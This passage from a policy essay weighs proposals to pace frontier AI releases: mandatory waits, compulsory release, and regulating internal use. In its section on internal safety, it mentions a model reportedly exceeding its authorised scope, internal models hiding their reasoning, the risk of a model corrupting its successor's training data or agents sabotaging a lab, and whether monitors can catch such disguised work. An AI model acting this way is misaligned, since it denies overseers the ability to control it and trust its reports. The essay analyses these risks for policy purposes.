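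Legislators would also have to define "release", or a company could satisfy the rule by selling a model at a price that hardly anyone would pay. Defining "research" would be harder, because a model that only repairs the laboratory's data-processing software still helps to build the next one. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a similar complaint about other parts of Amodei's plan, arguing that companies could game the risk reports and that tests and audits might have no consequences.

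### How much time a wait would buy

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it will last 14 days, though it could get longer. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. Anthropic describes these steps as experiments.

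Together, they could widen the gap between the laboratory and the public. Anthropic's researchers may use a new model to improve future ones after two weeks, while customers wait until the classifiers are ready. The delay to pretraining would help narrow the gap by postponing the next internal model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and it would take 26 generations to gain a year. Six waits of 90 days would add about a year and a half, which is within the one or two years that Amodei hoped to gain.

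These figures are upper limits. A 90-day wait might delay the next model by much less than 90 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, run experiments they have already designed and collect data during the wait.

Waiting also gives competitors who don't wait time to catch up. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Parekh reports. If each 90-day wait delayed American laboratories by the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore wants stricter controls on chip exports and coordination with China alongside the law. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI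 Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan mention new cures and cheap robotic labour. They still want the United States to prepare to slow automated AI research, beginning with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support work on the tools needed for such a slowdown.

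### Time to prepare

The best argument for a gap is that people can use the time to protect themselves. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few developers can afford to build a model that has it. The buffer is the time until the cost falls enough for many others to do the same. Toner argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences, because they can't expect to keep the ability rare for long.

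*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparations into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Suppose AI makes it easier to hold a hospital's records to ransom. Police can try to deter the criminals, the hospital can patch its software, and it can keep backups so that a successful attack does less harm. Bernardi and colleagues think this work will matter more as the number of capable developers grows, because controlling what they all build and sell will become harder.

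Project Glasswing used such a buffer by giving defenders Mythos Preview before most other developers could build anything comparable. It also shows that withholding a model is useful only if defenders know about it. If a developer alone has an ability for nine months and keeps it secret for six, everyone else has three months to prepare. If the developer announces the ability on the first day and gives defenders access, they have all nine months, even if customers still can't use the model.

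People also need time to change laws and institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions are far too slow for AI. Small failures can help them learn, such as Waymo's errors in construction zones and the AI prescription renewals that Utah's doctors wouldn't approve. But people learned of these failures only because the AI was already in limited use, and they can't learn this way from a model that never leaves the laboratory.

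Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the path from AI capability to impact is long. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, they want policymakers to focus on deployment and worry less about how fast capability grows. They also favour "resilience", the ability to respond quickly to unpredicted harms, over trying to prevent every harm in advance.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because it happened during an internal test. If deployment includes internal use, however, their argument supports controlling what models may do inside the laboratory. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Amodei's law would require a risk assessment whenever a company started using a frontier model internally, and would let regulators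 forbid that use.

### Small steps and large ones

OpenAI has long defended gradual release as a safety policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. The argument could be right even though the company also makes money from releases.

The time between releases determines the size of each step, just as a delay determines how far behind a user is. With a doubling every four months, releases three months apart bring steps of about 1.7, whereas a single release after a year brings a step of 8. The table follows the best model that the public can use under three policies, where 1 is the best model in existence at the start of the year:

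| Month | Release every three months | Release every three months, each model three months late | One release after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Largest step | 1.7 | 1.7 | 8 |

The public reaches the same level by the end of the year under the first and last policies. But with regular releases, a bank or a police force faces each new kind of fraud when it is only somewhat worse than the last, rather than facing all the changes at once after a single release.

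The middle column shows that a developer can delay releases without making the steps large. A developer that holds every model back for three months gives defenders a head start and still releases improvements in steps of 1.7. Steps become large when improvements accumulate between releases. If Anthropic's pause in general releases lasted for a year while its internal models kept improving at this pace, the next release could be a step of about 8, unless other companies had released comparable models in the meantime.

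Smaller steps don't help with every danger. A model that always fails at the last stage of an attack may need only a slight improvement to succeed, and then a step of 1.7 is as bad as a step of 8. Regular releases also give criminals better tools sooner. In month nine, the best public model available to them is 4.8 times as capable as at the start under the first policy, and no better under the last. This earlier access is the strongest objection to releasing everything immediately, and a reason to prefer giving defenders access first and then releasing models to the public regularly.

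With a fixed release schedule, faster progress means larger jumps between models. If capability doubled every month, models released three months apart would each be eight times as capable as the last. To keep that factor at 1.7, the developer would have to release a new model roughly every three weeks, leaving little time to test each one.

### What outsiders lose when a model stays inside

Patel expects the gap before release to grow unless the law prevents it. Building classifiers, preparing cloud services and teaching a model to design slides slow down a lab whose main aim is to improve its next model. New releases may also become unpopular as AI begins to replace office workers, and a company that expects to reach superintelligence first may care little about the extra revenue from its current model. He hopes that requiring companies to release their models would alert governments and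 the public, prevent one company from gaining too much power, and help developers find faults in their models.

Users can find faults that a small team would miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000. A team that runs 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. In a million public sessions it would happen about ten times, though someone would still have to notice and report it.

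Outsiders can now examine the laboratories' internal models too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, partly to find out whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

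Such evaluators are better placed than the public to detect some dangers, because they can examine training data and how a model behaves when it does AI research. Customers would see little of this behaviour, particularly if the public version refused to do such research, as Patel would allow. His rule would therefore test a model's general honesty and reliability more thoroughly than its conduct in AI research, the job that worries him most.

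The same exemption limits how much compulsory release could curb a developer's power. A government or a competitor could buy the model, but only the developer could use it to build a successor. Competition may be a better protection for now, since American laboratories are, in Amodei's view, rarely more than a few months apart. It would stop working if they all kept their best models to themselves, as Patel predicts they will. Brinton adds that secrecy makes the race between laboratories worse. That is plausible if companies overestimate rival models they can't see, although seeing a better model on sale could also make them hurry.

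Releasing a model seems to get a government's attention. The US government issued its order against Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. It had taken no comparable public step while only Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview. But the public evidence for the order was weak, so a release can also lead a government to act hastily.

### Whether a model can be safe enough for research but not for release

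Patel thinks a model that is too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares using it for that to keeping a pit bull away from the park but leaving it at home with a baby. In his view, the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model develop the next one.

This argument is persuasive when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that exceeds its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, could do more damage in a laboratory than in an ordinary office. It might corrupt its successor's training data, and the researchers might not notice, especially if it hid its reasoning, as some of the internal models that Mills describes have done.

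The argument is weaker when the danger comes from users, as it mainly did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic knows who its employees are, can log everything they do and can dismiss them. A laboratory can also use slower and more expensive monitoring for a few thousand staff than for millions of customers. So a model can be too dangerous to release to the public but still reasonably safe for some internal work.

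Patel answers that if monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of agents sabotaging the laboratory. Both tasks require a monitor to recognise harmful work that a person or an AI is trying to disguise. But a monitor might fail to catch bioweapons help only because jailbreakers keep inventing new disguises, which vetted staff don't usually do. Regulators would therefore need separate evidence about each task.

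His rule would also allow some misuse. A few customers will get past any safeguards, and they will do so earlier than if the developer had kept the model to itself. That harm has to be weighed against the risk of letting a model improve AI systems before outsiders have had a chance to find its faults. People who think rapid self-improvement is unlikely have little reason to accept the harm.

Theft is a risk whether or not a company releases a model, so it complicates the choice less than one might expect. Releasing a model usually means letting customers send it requests, while its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on servers that the company or its partners control. Release can add servers and partners that a thief could attack, and competitors can train their own models on the answers. But unreleased models also sit on servers, and Delaney and Acharya argued that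 these models are the ones most worth stealing. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers and, according to Parekh, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It was already using its models in those systems before it fixed the problems.

Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of this, telling Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model. This is a good reason to regulate internal use, but it doesn't show that release is safer, because a model could be dangerous both inside the company and after release.

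### When the model is on sale but few people use it

The arguments change once a model is public, even if hospitals, courts and most firms still make little use of it:

| | Unreleased model | Released model that few people use |
|---|---|---|
| Who can test it? | People the developer admits | Any customer, within the model's safeguards |
| Who can gain power from it? | Mainly the developer | Any customer, though rich ones can run more copies |
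| How can criminals use it? | By stealing it or with an insider's help | By getting past its safeguards |
| What can defenders do? | Prepare, if the developer tells them | Try it and prepare |
| What ends the gap? | One decision by a developer or government | Many separate decisions |

Secrecy and the concentration of power are therefore mostly problems with the gap before release. After release, slow adoption has a clearer safety benefit, because a fault in the model affects few essential services. If one hospital finds that an AI misses a drug interaction, others can learn about the fault before they install the system. Adoption usually spreads over years because each organisation decides for itself. A sudden change is still possible if a legislature opens a whole sector to AI at once, or if thousands of firms get the same AI through an update to software they already use.

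Even then, slow adoption protects people only from mistakes in systems they would have used, not from criminals, who need no licence or committee to adopt a new model. Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, criminals take 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI lets the criminals work out the exploit in one day and the hospital still takes 60, it is exposed for 59. To cut that back to 30, the hospital would have to install the fix within 31 days, and it might need AI to do that.
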